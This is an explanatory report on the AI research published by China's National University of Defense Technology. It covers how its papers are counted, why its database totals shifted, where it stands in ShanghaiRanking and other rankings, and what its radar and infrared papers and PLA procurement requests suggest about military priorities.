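# AI research published by China's National University of Defense Technology: output, rankings and openness

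## What is NUDT, and how are its AI papers counted?

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, headquartered in Changsha, Hunan province. Its engineers built the Tianhe supercomputers, and its researchers publish openly in machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Outsiders often study those papers to learn what the Chinese military is doing in AI, mostly through bibliometrics, the measurement of research by counting papers, citations and co-authors. The totals differ a good deal between sources, largely because the sources count papers differently.

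NUDT traces its origins to the Military Academy of Engineering, which the PLA opened in Harbin in 1953. According to the timeline on NUDT's *About* page, the academy moved south in 1970 as the Changsha Institute of Technology and took its present name in 1978. *One Step Forward, One Step Back for PLA Military Education*, a 2018 article in China Brief, described a reform that cut China's military schools from 67 to 43. Of the 43, only NUDT and the National Defense University answer directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. NUDT's English self-description, *At A Glance*, calls it "a comprehensive research university" and doesn't mention the Commission.

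The same reform made NUDT much bigger by merging five military colleges into it in 2017: the University of International Relations, the National Defense Information Institute, the Xi'an Communication Institute, the College of Electronic Engineering, and the College of Meteorology and Oceanography of the PLA University of Science and Technology. NUDT also absorbed the Sixty-Third Research Institute. It says it has 14 colleges and institutes and more than 4,000 faculty, but those figures date from about 2024 and its makeup has changed since. In May 2025, the Commission made NUDT's College of Information and Communication part of the basis for a new university in Wuhan, according to *New academies to boost military training* (Jiang, 2025) in the state newspaper China Daily.

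MDWiki's *National University of Defense Technology*, a 2024 copy of the Wikipedia article, has a list of eleven colleges. Judging by their subjects, four of them do most of the AI work: Intelligence Science and Technology, Computer Science and Technology, Systems Engineering, and Electronic Science and Technology. The names can mislead a little. "Systems engineering" sounds remote from AI, yet a Chinese-language notice that NUDT posted in May 2025 describes a key laboratory in that college whose staff build the data standards and data products on which military algorithms depend. (The occasion for the notice was a song the laboratory had helped to write about data.)

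### Conferences and journals

In AI, a conference paper is a full publication, whereas in most sciences a conference talk only previews a journal article. The main AI conferences send full papers to reviewers and reject most of them. Authors get an answer within a few months of a fixed deadline, while a journal may take a year or more, and the field moves so fast that few researchers want to wait. Many still write a longer version for a journal afterwards, because journals allow more room for proofs and experiments and some universities give them more weight in promotions.

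Accounts of NUDT's work often mention the same few conferences and journals. CVPR (the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) is the leading conference on how computers interpret images. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) covers machine learning in general. ICRA (the International Conference on Robotics and Automation) and IROS (the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems) are the two major robotics conferences. The IEEE Transactions are journals from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, each with its own subject, such as pattern analysis or remote sensing.

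The same work can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, so a count that includes all three may count it more than once. However, counting only journal articles misses some of the best AI work.

### The four choices behind a count

Every count of NUDT's AI papers, including those used in ShanghaiRanking and other league tables, depends on four decisions: which database to search, which papers to classify as AI, which names to accept as NUDT, and how to divide credit for joint papers.

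The choice of database matters mainly because of language. In a March 2021 data brief, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that China's security forces, military and police combined, had published 93 percent of their AI papers in Chinese. That figure is not specific to NUDT. In a later supplement, CSET examined the 37 universities that the PLA administers, and NUDT was among those it searched for. From 2010 through 2020, these universities also published more AI papers in CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure, the largest database of Chinese-language research) than outside it, although their output outside CNKI had grown since 2017. The supplement has no separate figures for NUDT, its data end in 2020, and no newer breakdown by language has been found.

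So someone who searches only an English-language database may see the smaller part of the record. Chinese and international databases do overlap, though. NUDT has had its own Chinese-language journal since 1956, and both CNKI and the international database Scopus index it, according to SciOpen's *Journal of National University of Defense Technology* page. To cover more of the record, CSET merged CNKI with five other sources, including Web of Science and the preprint server arXiv.

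NUDT does so much radar and aerospace engineering that its total of AI papers could change considerably depending on how those papers are identified. CSET used a list of Chinese and English keywords and counted a paper as AI if its title, abstract or full text matched at least one. The same test works in both languages, but it is broad. A radar paper that uses a neural network for one step can qualify, and CSET says its results include applications of AI as well as fundamental research. In other studies, CSET trained a model to recognise AI papers in English and kept keywords for the Chinese ones. It has also used research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers outside the group, and counted every paper in a cluster with a high enough share of AI papers.

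CSET's appendix lists six search terms for NUDT's name. Two are Chinese (国防科技大学 and 国防科学技术大学) and four are English (National University of Defense Technology, National Defense Technology University, NUDT and NDTU). A search for "National University of Defense Technology" alone will miss papers that use "National Defense Technology University" or give only a Chinese address. Searching for one Chinese name will also miss the other, because the shorter form contracts 科学技术 ("science and technology") to 科技. CSET left some variants off the printed list for clarity. A careful search would also include at least the British spelling, "Defence".

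The 2017 merger makes the name problem worse. CSET's printed list has no entry for the Xi'an Communication Institute. It does include the PLA University of Science and Technology, whose meteorologists went to NUDT, but next to the terms for the Army Engineering University. This made little difference to CSET's count, which combined all the military universities. Anyone counting NUDT alone has to decide whether to include a 2015 paper from one of the five colleges. Any list of name variants will also miss military scientists who publish under cover names.

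Many of the newer counts use OpenAlex, a free database of research publications, which uses an algorithm to match the address text on each paper to a registry of institutions. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that the University of British Columbia alone appears under almost 200,000 different strings of text. For most academic institutions, OpenAlex puts its precision (the share of matches that are right) above 98 percent and its recall (the share of an institution's papers that it finds) above 90 percent. Even at 90 percent recall, it would miss 5,000 papers from a university that had published 50,000.

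The last decision is how to divide the credit. Suppose a paper has four authors, two from NUDT, one from Tsinghua University in Beijing and one from Oxford. Full counting credits each of the three institutions with one whole paper. Fractional counting divides credit for one paper among either the four authors or the three institutions.

| | NUDT | Tsinghua | Oxford | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
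| Fractional, by author | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fractional, by institution | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

Depending on the counting method, NUDT's credit for the same paper ranges from a third to one. CSET used full counting, so a paper counts once for NUDT no matter how many NUDT authors it has. Full counting shows how many papers NUDT contributed to, and it raises the totals of institutions that collaborate widely. Fractional counting by author comes closer to measuring how much of the work NUDT's own people did, but it assumes that all authors contributed equally, which is rarely true.

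Nature Index's *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)* page shows how widely paper counts and fractional shares can differ. It lists both for selected journals from December 2022 through November 2023. These are natural-science journals, not AI ones, but the shares are calculated the same way. In Geophysical Research Letters, NUDT had 10 papers and a fractional share of 8.26, so most of the author credit went to its own staff. In Applied Physics Letters, it had 9 papers and a share of 2.82. Its single paper in the European Physical Journal C gave it a share of 0.00, presumably because the author list was very long.

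### Why the Rankless totals jumped

Rankless, a website that the Center for Collective Learning at Corvinus University of Budapest builds from OpenAlex data, has some of the most convenient totals for NUDT, but they should be read with caution. On 9 September 2025, its *National University of Defense Technology* page credited the university with 36.4 thousand papers, 5.6 thousand of them in AI. On 30 March 2026, it listed 50.5 thousand papers, 8.5 thousand of them in AI. Taken at face value, these totals mean that NUDT's lifetime output grew by 39 percent in under seven months, and its AI output by 52 percent.

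Very little of that increase, if any, can be new research. Rankless listed 35.4 thousand papers for NUDT in April 2025, and the total rose by about a thousand in the five months to September. At that pace it would have gained perhaps 1.3 thousand more by the end of March, but it gained 14.1 thousand.

One reason is that the September total comes from the main site and the March total from a separate "alpha" version. Two other universities allow a comparison of the two versions.

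| Institution | Main site (thousand papers) | Alpha site (thousand papers) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Tsing Hua University, Taiwan | 44.3 (25 March 2026) | 51.5 (27 March 2026) | +16% |
| PLA Army Engineering University | 8.3 (17 March 2026 or earlier) | 11.9 (1 April 2026) | +43% |
| NUDT | 36.4 (9 September 2025) | 50.5 (30 March 2026) | +39% |

Rankless' *National Tsing Hua University* pages on the main and alpha sites differ by seven thousand papers. The Taiwanese university could not have written that many in the two days between them, so the gap has to come from the data. The comparison is weaker for Rankless' *PLA Army Engineering University* pages, since the copy from the main site may be older than its date, but the difference between the two versions is close to NUDT's.

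It is less clear what changed in the data. The most obvious possible cause is Walden, OpenAlex's rewrite of its whole database, which launched in November 2025 with 190 million additional works, though most of those works probably had little effect on NUDT's figures. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared OpenAlex before and after the rewrite for the publication years 2018 to 2024 and found only 1.05 percent more journal articles, but 540 percent more repository records and 42 percent fewer records labeled "conference". Rankless' *Data release* (2026), from August, uses a filter that drops all uncited works. If Rankless was already using that filter, it would also have screened out much of the new material.

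Because Rankless counts only cited papers, its total can also grow when OpenAlex detects more references. Haupka also found that OpenAlex was detecting many more than before, including 15 percent more in articles from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, where NUDT's engineers are likely to publish. An uncited paper can therefore enter the total years after its publication, once OpenAlex detects a reference to it.

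Affiliation data look like the better explanation. OpenAlex reported in its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) that in the first quarter of the year it had filled in 23.9 million missing affiliation strings, which restored the institutions on about 20 million works. Such a repair raises a university's total without any new papers. Something similar seems to have happened at the University of Arizona. Han (2026) reported in *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops* that the university's count for 2024 had risen from 7,951 to 9,492 between November 2025 and May 2026, and another user suggested better attribution to institutions as one possible cause.

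Jahn (2025) found in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* that affiliation coverage had dropped, probably because publishers supplied too little data, though the move to Walden also seems to have caused technical faults. Some of the 20 million works may therefore only have regained affiliations they had in September 2025, and those works would explain none of NUDT's rise. The counts were also unstable that autumn. Sterligov (2025), in *changing counts of papers linked to institutions?*, checked the Technical University of Munich's 2020 papers journal by journal, and the count for one journal went from 14 in June to 3 in early November and back to 14 within days.

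Rankless' own processing can also change the totals. Its releases of 13 and 15 August 2026 used the same OpenAlex snapshot, but the later one had 7.1 million more works. A change in the data therefore accounts for nearly all of NUDT's jump, but it is unknown how much of the jump came from OpenAlex and how much from Rankless.

The AI figure is the less reliable of the two. *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex* (Priem, 2025) lists topics among the rewrite's improvements, so some of NUDT's older papers may have been newly labeled as AI. The AI papers grew by 52 percent and everything else by about 36 percent, which is consistent with that explanation. Rankless also treats "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" as a field separate from "Artificial Intelligence", so its AI total may leave out papers that most people in the field would include. Counting NUDT's papers by year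 of publication in a single snapshot of the database would give a better trend.

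## Where does NUDT rank in AI research among Chinese and world institutions?

ShanghaiRanking, a consultancy best known for its annual ranking of world universities, places NUDT 32nd in the world for artificial intelligence. This is the most useful single figure available because it is recent and covers only NUDT. NUDT ranks much higher in aerospace engineering and remote sensing, and lower in robotics and computer science.

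| Subject | 2026 edition | 2023 or 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace engineering | 6 | 6 |
| Remote sensing | 13 | 26 |
| Artificial intelligence | 32 | subject did not exist |
| Telecommunication engineering | 43 | 76–100 |
| Robotics | 76–100 | subject did not exist |
| Computer science | 101–150 | 76–100 |

Most of the 2026 ranks come from ShanghaiRanking's page for NUDT as it stood in November 2026, and the older ones from an earlier copy of the same page. ShanghaiRanking gives only a band below 50th place. *湖南11所高校141个学科上榜，中南大学矿业工程蝉联全球第一* (2026), an article in the provincial newspaper Hunan Daily (湖南日报), confirms that the ranks are from the 2026 edition. It appeared on 15 September, the day ShanghaiRanking released the 2026 tables, and gives the same ranks for aerospace, remote sensing and AI, as well as the telecommunications rank. NUDT's 6th place in aerospace is a small recovery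 from 7th in 2025. NUDT is also the only university in Hunan among the world's top 50 in AI, although it appears in only 15 subject tables, compared with 43 for Central South University, also in Changsha.

According to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai universities secure four first places in Global Ranking of Academic Subjects* (2025), ShanghaiRanking introduced AI and robotics as subjects only in 2025, so there is no long-term trend in its AI rankings.

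The number of mainland Chinese universities above NUDT in the 2026 tables is not established here, but the 2025 AI ranking allows a rough estimate. Tsinghua University was 2nd that year and Zhejiang University 4th. *SUSTech's Artificial Intelligence discipline places in top 20 of ShanghaiRanking's Global Ranking* (Cremin, 2025) reports that the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen was 18th in the world and 7th on the mainland, so seven of the top 18 were mainland universities. If the proportion was the same among the 31 places above NUDT in 2026, about twelve mainland universities would be ahead of it.

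Some counts of "Chinese" universities include Hong Kong, which can make them higher. Linh (2025), in *Singapore's Nanyang Technological University crowned world's best for AI*, counted ten Chinese institutions in the 2025 top 20. At most nine of the ten can have been on the mainland, because the seventh mainland university was in 18th place.

In robotics, mainland universities took 6th, 8th and 9th place in 2025. NUDT was in the 76–100 band, so many more of them may rank above it. No mainland university came first in either subject in 2026, judging by *机构发布"2026世界一流学科排名"* (2026), from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), which lists the 22 subjects they led.

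### How the score works

ShanghaiRanking scores each university on up to nine indicators. For each one, it divides the university's value by that of the best university in the subject, takes the square root, and multiplies the result by a weight:

points = weight × √(university's value ÷ leader's value)

A university with a quarter of the leader's papers therefore gets half the points, and one with a hundredth gets a tenth of the points. A university's total score is the sum of its points on all the indicators.

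When the indicators are combined, the square root favors universities that do moderately well on all of them, though it doesn't change the order on any single indicator. Suppose two indicators have a weight of 100 each, and University A has 25 percent of the leader's value on both, while University B has 64 percent on one and nothing on the other. A scores 100 and B scores 80, but without the square root A would score 50 and B 64.

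| | First indicator | Second indicator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A, with square root | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| University B, with square root | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| University A, without | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| University B, without | 64 | 0 | 64 |

ShanghaiRanking's formula puts A ahead of B, although B would lead on plain shares. It also understates the gaps between the leaders. A university with half the top university's points on an indicator has only a quarter as many papers, prizes or editors.

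ShanghaiRanking's *Global Ranking of Academic Subjects Methodology 2025* (2025) defines the indicators. Four concern the faculty: winners of major international prizes, researchers on the analytics company Clarivate's Highly Cited list, chief editors of journals, and officers of international academic organizations. A fifth counts prizes that staff won while at the university. The other four concern papers:

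- **Top journals and conferences:** papers in a short list of outlets that academics nominate in a survey.
- **Q1 papers:** papers in journals that rank in the top quarter of their category by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal.
- **Citation impact:** citations per paper relative to the world average for the same category, year and type of publication.
- **International collaboration:** the share of papers with author addresses in at least two countries.

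The 2025 edition used papers from 2020 through 2024. ShanghaiRanking's *Global Ranking of Academic Subjects* page still lists nine indicators in five categories for 2026, so the general design hasn't changed, though the weights may have.

Seven of the nine indicators are counts, which favor large universities; the other two, citation impact and international collaboration, are ratios. The 2017 merger made NUDT much larger before the 2020–2024 window began, so its rank partly reflects its size. The definitions also include no rule for dividing credit for joint papers, which suggests that each institution gets full credit.

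A separate rule for citation impact gives full marks to any university at or above a ceiling. The ceiling is the highest value in the subject or twice the average across its universities, whichever is lower. If the average were 1.1, for example, universities with impacts of 2.2 and 3.0 would both get full marks. This stops a university from gaining a huge lead on the indicator through a few very highly cited papers.

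ShanghaiRanking's method probably lowers NUDT's position. It takes papers from Web of Science and InCites, which leave out most of the Chinese-language literature where, at least through 2020, China's military universities published most of their AI papers. It also rewards foreign co-authorship, which is harder for a military university. NUDT's page lists a score of 4.7 for international collaboration but doesn't name the subject, so the score can't be treated as an AI figure.

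### Why NUDT ranks higher in AI than in computer science

NUDT ranks 32nd in AI but outside the top 100 in computer science, which is odd because AI is usually considered part of computer science. One possible explanation is that ShanghaiRanking favors journals, where NUDT's engineers publish a lot. Three of the four indicators based on papers use only journal articles and reviews, and a NeurIPS paper can help a university only through the list of top journals and conferences.

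But the same is true in computer science. ShanghaiRanking uses 26 top conferences for computer science and AI, the only two subjects where it uses conferences at all, and the three journal indicators have the same definitions in both. A preference for journals would raise NUDT in both tables, so it can't explain the gap by itself. It could still contribute if journals had a larger weight in AI than in computer science, or if NUDT's journal papers were concentrated in AI. (It is also unclear how many conference papers ShanghaiRanking really counts. Its definition of the indicator adds that only publications classified as "Article" or "Review" are considered, and doesn't explain how that applies to conferences.)

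A likelier cause is how ShanghaiRanking sorts papers into subjects. It assigns each Web of Science category to a subject, and before 2025 it had no AI subject. NUDT was then in the 76–100 band for computer science. NUDT is now 32nd in AI and in the 101–150 band for computer science. The fall in computer science would be expected if the new subject had taken some of NUDT's strongest papers, but improvement at other universities could also explain it.

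A university's rank also depends on how strong its competitors are. Rankless credits NUDT with similar numbers of papers in aerospace engineering (12.8 thousand) and electrical and electronic engineering (11.8 thousand). But in the older copy of NUDT's ShanghaiRanking page, it was 6th in aerospace engineering and in the 101–150 band in electrical and electronic engineering. Far more universities do serious work in electrical engineering than in aerospace. NUDT's ranks in AI and computer science likewise don't show how much it publishes in each.

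Prizes might also play a part. ShanghaiRanking found suitable prizes for only 35 of its subjects in 2025, and an old university with several laureates gains no points from them in the other subjects. We can't tell how much each of these causes contributes without the scores for each indicator in both subjects.

### The overall ranking

NUDT has also climbed in the Academic Ranking of World Universities, ShanghaiRanking's table for whole institutions. It was in the 601–700 band in 2022, 501–600 in 2023, 401–500 in 2024 and 301–400 in 2026, a rise of between 201 and 399 places in four years.

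NUDT's improvement in the overall ranking is real, but it is weak evidence of its standing in AI. The ranking depends on Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals, highly cited researchers, papers in Nature and Science, and the total number of indexed papers in all subjects, so a university could rise a long way through physics or materials science alone.

An institution's overall position can depend heavily on what a ranking measures. SCImago, a Spanish research group that ranks institutions, has an undated profile of NUDT that gives percentiles, where lower is better. NUDT is in the 3rd percentile for innovation, which SCImago measures through patents, the 12th for research, and the 55th for "societal" impact, which is based partly on an institution's web pages. NUDT's website therefore affects its overall position, though few people would judge a military university's research by it.

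### Conference papers

CSRankings, a website that the computer scientist Emery Berger started at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, counts papers that listed faculty members publish at selected conferences. It leaves out prizes, citations and reputation. It splits each paper equally among its authors and gives a university only the shares of its listed faculty. If a paper has four authors and two are from NUDT, a listed professor and a student, NUDT gets 0.25 of a paper.

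When a user selects several areas, CSRankings adds one to the university's count in each and takes the geometric mean of the results. This rewards breadth even more than ShanghaiRanking's square root does. A university with a count of 15 in both computer vision and machine learning scores √(16 × 16) = 16, while one with 30 in computer vision and none in machine learning scores √(31 × 1), or about 5.6. CSRankings lists robotics outside its AI group, so any papers NUDT publishes at ICRA and IROS don't count toward its AI ranking.

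Chinese universities do better in CSRankings than in ShanghaiRanking. *China's Tsinghua University named world's best for AI* (Ngo, 2026) reports that Tsinghua and Peking University were first and second in CSRankings' 2026 AI ranking, and that five other Chinese institutions were in the top ten. ShanghaiRanking's 2025 AI table had only two Chinese universities in its top ten. A plausible reason is that CSRankings counts conference papers, while ShanghaiRanking also gives credit for prizes and editorships, which older Western universities have had longer to collect.

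Even first place in CSRankings depends on the settings. Peking University's *PKU Dominates in Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 CSRankings* (2026) ranks Peking University first in AI, while Ngo ranks Tsinghua first. Both may be right, because CSRankings has a broad AI group that contains a narrower area also called artificial intelligence. Anyone who quotes a position should therefore give the areas and years selected.

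This report does not establish NUDT's position in CSRankings. A low rank wouldn't necessarily mean that NUDT publishes little at the main conferences. Volunteers maintain the faculty list, and each entry needs a personal web page. If a military university's staff have few public pages, many of its professors may be missing from the list, and their papers would not be counted. The effect could be large, because a few people can produce much of a university's output. At Peking University, thirteen faculty members each published more than ten papers at leading conferences.

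Counting papers at individual conferences would avoid the problem with the faculty list, but this report also lacks NUDT's 2024 to 2026 totals for CVPR, NeurIPS, ICRA, IROS and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). The 8.5 thousand AI papers on Rankless can't replace those totals, because they span decades and mix journals with conferences of very different quality.

Researchers can compile the counts from the proceedings, though some conferences take more work than others. IEEE Xplore, the IEEE's digital library, covers CVPR, ICRA and IROS and lets users search by author affiliation. The NeurIPS and ICML proceedings sites list authors without their institutions, so researchers have to get the affiliations from the papers. NeurIPS meets in December, so its 2026 proceedings will be the last of the five to appear.

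The simplest rule would be to count each main-conference paper with at least one NUDT address once, exclude workshop papers, and report separately how many have a first author from NUDT. Without the second figure, the total could make NUDT look like the leader of projects in which it had a minor part. The count also needs a rule for robotics, because researchers who publish in the journal IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters can present their articles at ICRA or IROS, but the articles stay in the journal and a count of the proceedings misses them.

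### Highly cited papers

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, runs the Critical Technology Tracker, which counts only high-impact papers, meaning the 10 percent most cited in their field. It uses fractional counting, which divides the credit for each paper among the contributing institutions. A university with 1,000 papers outside the top 10 percent would score lower than one with 20 papers in it.

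ASPI's tracker treats machine learning, natural language processing and adversarial AI (attacks on AI systems and defenses against them) as separate technologies, each with its own list of leading institutions, and has no single table for AI. NUDT could be near the top of one list and absent from another, so a claim that ASPI ranks it "fifth in AI" would make no sense unless it named the technology.

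Most of the tracker's well-known results are about China as a whole. ASPI's first report (2023) found that China led in 37 of 44 technologies. The tracker now covers 74, and a 2026 update in The Strategist, *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, puts advanced robotics and autonomous systems at high risk of a Chinese monopoly. ASPI uses that label when one country has at least eight of the ten leading institutions and at least three times as much high-impact research as the next country. The label does not show whether NUDT is one of those institutions.

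It's risky to guess at rankings, because an older result shows that the strongest Chinese institution need not belong to the PLA even in a plainly military technology. In a snapshot of 23 defense-related technologies, ASPI (2023) gave China 73.3 percent of the high-impact research on detecting and tracking hypersonic weapons, 5.2 times the share of the second-place country. Nine of the ten leading institutions were Chinese. The top one was Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which answers to China's civilian industry ministry.

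This report does not establish where NUDT ranks in the tracker. In 2025, ASPI added world and national rankings by technology for more than 40 universities to a separate database, the *China Defence Universities Tracker*. NUDT isn't among the database's three free profiles, so NUDT's rankings may well exist behind a paywall.

### Why the measures disagree

A university can do well on one of these measures and badly on another even when the data are accurate. NUDT would do best on a measure that rewards size and journal articles, and might do worse on one that depends on a public faculty list. Its 32nd place in AI is good evidence that it is a substantial research university by world standards, but weaker evidence about the quality of its typical AI paper, because most of ShanghaiRanking's indicators grow with a university's size.

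| Measure | What earns credit | NUDT's position | Why it can differ from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiRanking, AI | Papers, citations, prizes, editorships and foreign co-authorship | 32nd in the world (2026) | Favors large universities and journal articles |
| ShanghaiRanking, overall | Prizes, highly cited researchers and papers in all subjects | 301–400 (2026) | Can rise with no change in AI |
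| CSRankings | Listed faculty's shares of papers at selected conferences | Not established | Ignores journals and any professor missing from its list |
| ASPI technology tracker | Shares of the 10 percent most cited papers, by technology | Not established | Ignores most papers and has no single AI table |
| Rankless | All cited papers in its database | No rank; 8.5 thousand AI papers (March 2026) | Covers decades and changes when the database does |
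| Counts at five conferences | Accepted papers with a NUDT address | Not established | Shows participation, which may be minor, and leaves out journals |

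## What do NUDT's AI papers show about Chinese military research priorities?

NUDT's papers show that its researchers have worked steadily on recognizing objects in radar and infrared images. The PLA has been asking companies for similar technology. The papers are much weaker evidence of how the military ranks its priorities, because they leave out secret work and mostly cover subjects that civilian universities also study.

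### CSET's count by topic

The main attempt to infer priorities from publications is CSET's *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (2021), by Murdick, Chou and colleagues. They started with 49,105 AI papers that Chinese military and police authors had published in CNKI from 2010 through 2019. To identify the papers' topics, they used about 127,000 research clusters into which CSET had already sorted 104.8 million papers from around the world, based on the citations between them. The 49,105 papers fell into 14,238 of those clusters.

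Many of the clusters had little to do with AI. An army doctor's paper on using a neural network to read scans may cite mostly medical papers, which puts it in a medical cluster. The researchers therefore kept a cluster only if at least 25 percent of its papers concerned AI, which left 13,093 papers. They labeled a cluster as computer vision, robotics or language processing if at least 25 percent of its papers were on that subject and no other label was more common. They put the remaining clusters in a general group.

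| Type of cluster | Papers, all security forces | Share | Papers, category that includes NUDT | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 6,661 | 51% | 3,190 | 47% |
| Computer vision | 5,503 | 42% | 2,963 | 44% |
| Robotics | 546 | 4% | 304 | 5% |
| Language processing | 383 | 3% | 283 | 4% |
| Total | 13,093 | | 6,740 | |

None of these figures covers NUDT alone. The totals for all security forces include two police organizations, which account for about 9 percent of the papers. The narrower category combines NUDT with the PLA's ground force, the Academy of Military Science and several other bodies. The data end in 2019, and there seems to be no newer comparable count.

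Computer vision is far ahead of robotics and language, but the robotics figure is probably too low. The general group includes path planning and multi-target tracking, and most people would count planning a robot's path as robotics. The filter also removed 73 percent of the AI papers. Some of those must have been about using AI in other fields, such as engineering, where an army's practical interests might be easiest to see.

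Murdick and colleagues report one result for NUDT by name, that it wrote 10 of the 18 papers in a cluster on how robots cross difficult terrain. One of them, from 2011, was about automated navigation for off-road driving. All ten came from a laboratory in NUDT's school of intelligence science. The school says that investment in research on unmanned combat, precision guidance and related subjects is more than 300 million yuan.

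Ten papers in ten years is few for a university of this size. Murdick and colleagues picked the cluster as an example and don't present it as NUDT's largest. The 18 papers may be only those with military or police authors. If so, NUDT's share can't be compared with civilian universities' work on the same problem. The school's account of its spending is better evidence of a military purpose than the ten papers.

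### Five recent papers

The CSET study used Chinese-language papers, but the security forces' English-language papers covered almost all of the same AI clusters, so recent English preprints are a reasonable place to look for newer work. The five below appeared between September 2025 and November 2026. Each has at least one NUDT author and came up in a search for a topic chosen in advance, such as radar images or clustering. They are examples of NUDT's research and can't be used to judge how common each subject is there. The searches turned up no confirmed recent NUDT paper in robotics, but they matched words in the text rather than authors' affiliations, so this is weak evidence about NUDT's output.

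Three of the five papers concern synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radar echoes collected as an aircraft or satellite moves. SAR works at night and through cloud, but its images have a grainy noise called speckle. *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop speckle from interfering with the training of a foundation model, which learns from a large collection of unlabeled images and can then be adapted to many tasks.

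A common way to train such a model is to hide parts of an image and have the model fill them in. Speckle makes this harder because it multiplies the true brightness of each point by a random factor:

measured brightness = true brightness × speckle

Suppose the true brightness is 10 and the speckle factor is 1.3. The radar measures 13, so training penalizes a model that correctly predicts 10 and pushes its next prediction up. If the factor is 0.8 in another image, the radar measures 8 and training pushes the prediction down. With squared error, the size of the push (the gradient) is 2 × 10 × (1 − speckle), or −6 in the first case and +4 in the second. The pushes cancel out on average, but each one is noise unrelated to what is in the picture.

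The NUDT team addressed this by training the model to predict filtered versions of each image instead of raw pixels. They used fixed filters at six scales and let training determine the weight of each scale. Some of the filters compare neighboring regions by the ratio of their brightness. Simulated speckle changed the resulting target about a hundredth as much as it changed the pixels. When the model was given only one labeled example of each vehicle type, the new target raised its accuracy on MSTAR, a standard test set, from 71.7 to 93.4 percent. It improved ship detection by only 1.1 points. The model ranked first on ten of twelve benchmarks and second on the other two.

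The training images show vehicles, ships and aircraft, and the paper's introduction mentions no military use. But NUDT tests the model on MSTAR, a dataset that the American military made public. The reference list of *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026), a paper on another radar foundation model, gives the US Air Force Research Laboratory as the dataset's source.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that shares six authors with *SARATR-X-v2*, comes closest to stating a military purpose. It reviews about 260 research contributions and describes the task as finding possible targets in a large radar image and then identifying each one, down to telling a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330. The uses it lists include fishery supervision, traffic management, public safety and national defense. It also calls for systems that can withstand electronic jamming,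 a concern mainly for armed forces.

The survey has no new experiment and ends with a call for larger datasets, fairer benchmarks and safe sharing of code. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026), which has several NUDT authors, proposes a fair benchmark for radar foundation models. A benchmark is useful to anyone who builds such models, including NUDT's competitors.

The fourth paper, *Dynamic High-frequency Convolution for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), is about distinguishing small targets in infrared images from bright corners of buildings and broken clouds. A distant ship or drone may cover only a few pixels and have no visible shape. These are all hard for a detector to tell apart because each appears as a sudden change in brightness.

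An ordinary neural network applies the same learned filters everywhere in an image. The NUDT team's version generates new filters for each small region and keeps their weights between −1 and 1. A filter with both positive and negative weights can cancel out areas of even brightness and respond to sudden changes. For example, the weights −0.5, 1 and −0.5 give 0 for three equally bright pixels (7, 7, 7) but 2 when the middle one is brighter (7, 9, 7). Limiting the weights to this range makes it easier for the network to learn such filters, though it doesn't force the weights to add up to zero as they do in this example.

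The team put these filters into seven existing detectors and tested them on two sets of real images. In a detector called DNANet, the best placement of the filters raised the overlap between predicted and actual targets from 72.0 to 78.4 percent. False alarms fell by almost half, and the detector ran about 6 percent slower. The filters weren't always the best design the team compared, but they did well in more detectors than the alternatives did.

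Li, Xiao and colleagues list maritime surveillance, drone monitoring and traffic management as uses for infrared small target detection. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey of the field, instead lists early-warning and missile-tracking systems. Researchers can describe the same problem in civilian or military terms, so the uses they name are poor evidence of who will use the work.

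The last paper, *Learning Disentangled Representations for Generalized Multi-view Clustering* (2026), is the hardest to connect with the military. It has one co-author from NUDT, Xinwang Liu, a professor at the School of Computer. Multi-view clustering sorts unlabeled items into groups using several kinds of data about each, such as a photograph and its caption. Another co-author is interested in healthcare applications.

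The clustering paper presents a general method. The two radar models papers, the infrared paper and the radar survey cover dual-use sensing, which has both civilian and military applications. The survey does mention defense, but none of the five papers describes a weapon or a military system.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement documents are a more direct record of what the military wants than research papers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a later CSET study, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The study concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The requests come from the PLA as a whole, and the study doesn't single out NUDT.

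| Subject | In the papers | In the procurement requests |
|---|---|---|
| Radar images | Three of the five recent NUDT papers | Target recognition that combines satellite radar with optical images and video |
| Targets hidden in clutter | NUDT's infrared detector | Removing clutter from sensor data, and helping missiles tell targets from background |
| Off-road robots | Ten NUDT papers, 2010–2019 | Mostly outside the study, which left robotics for later |
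| Language | 3 percent of the security forces' papers in AI clusters, 2010–2019 | Translation, monitoring of news and social media, and support for commanders' decisions |

The university's sensing research overlaps substantially with the PLA's requests. NUDT's detector, which picks out a few bright pixels against broken cloud, addresses much the same problem as a request to remove background clutter, although nothing links the detector to any particular request. Multi-view clustering is much more loosely related to the PLA's many requests for combining data from different sensors, since a hospital could use the same method to combine scans with patient records.

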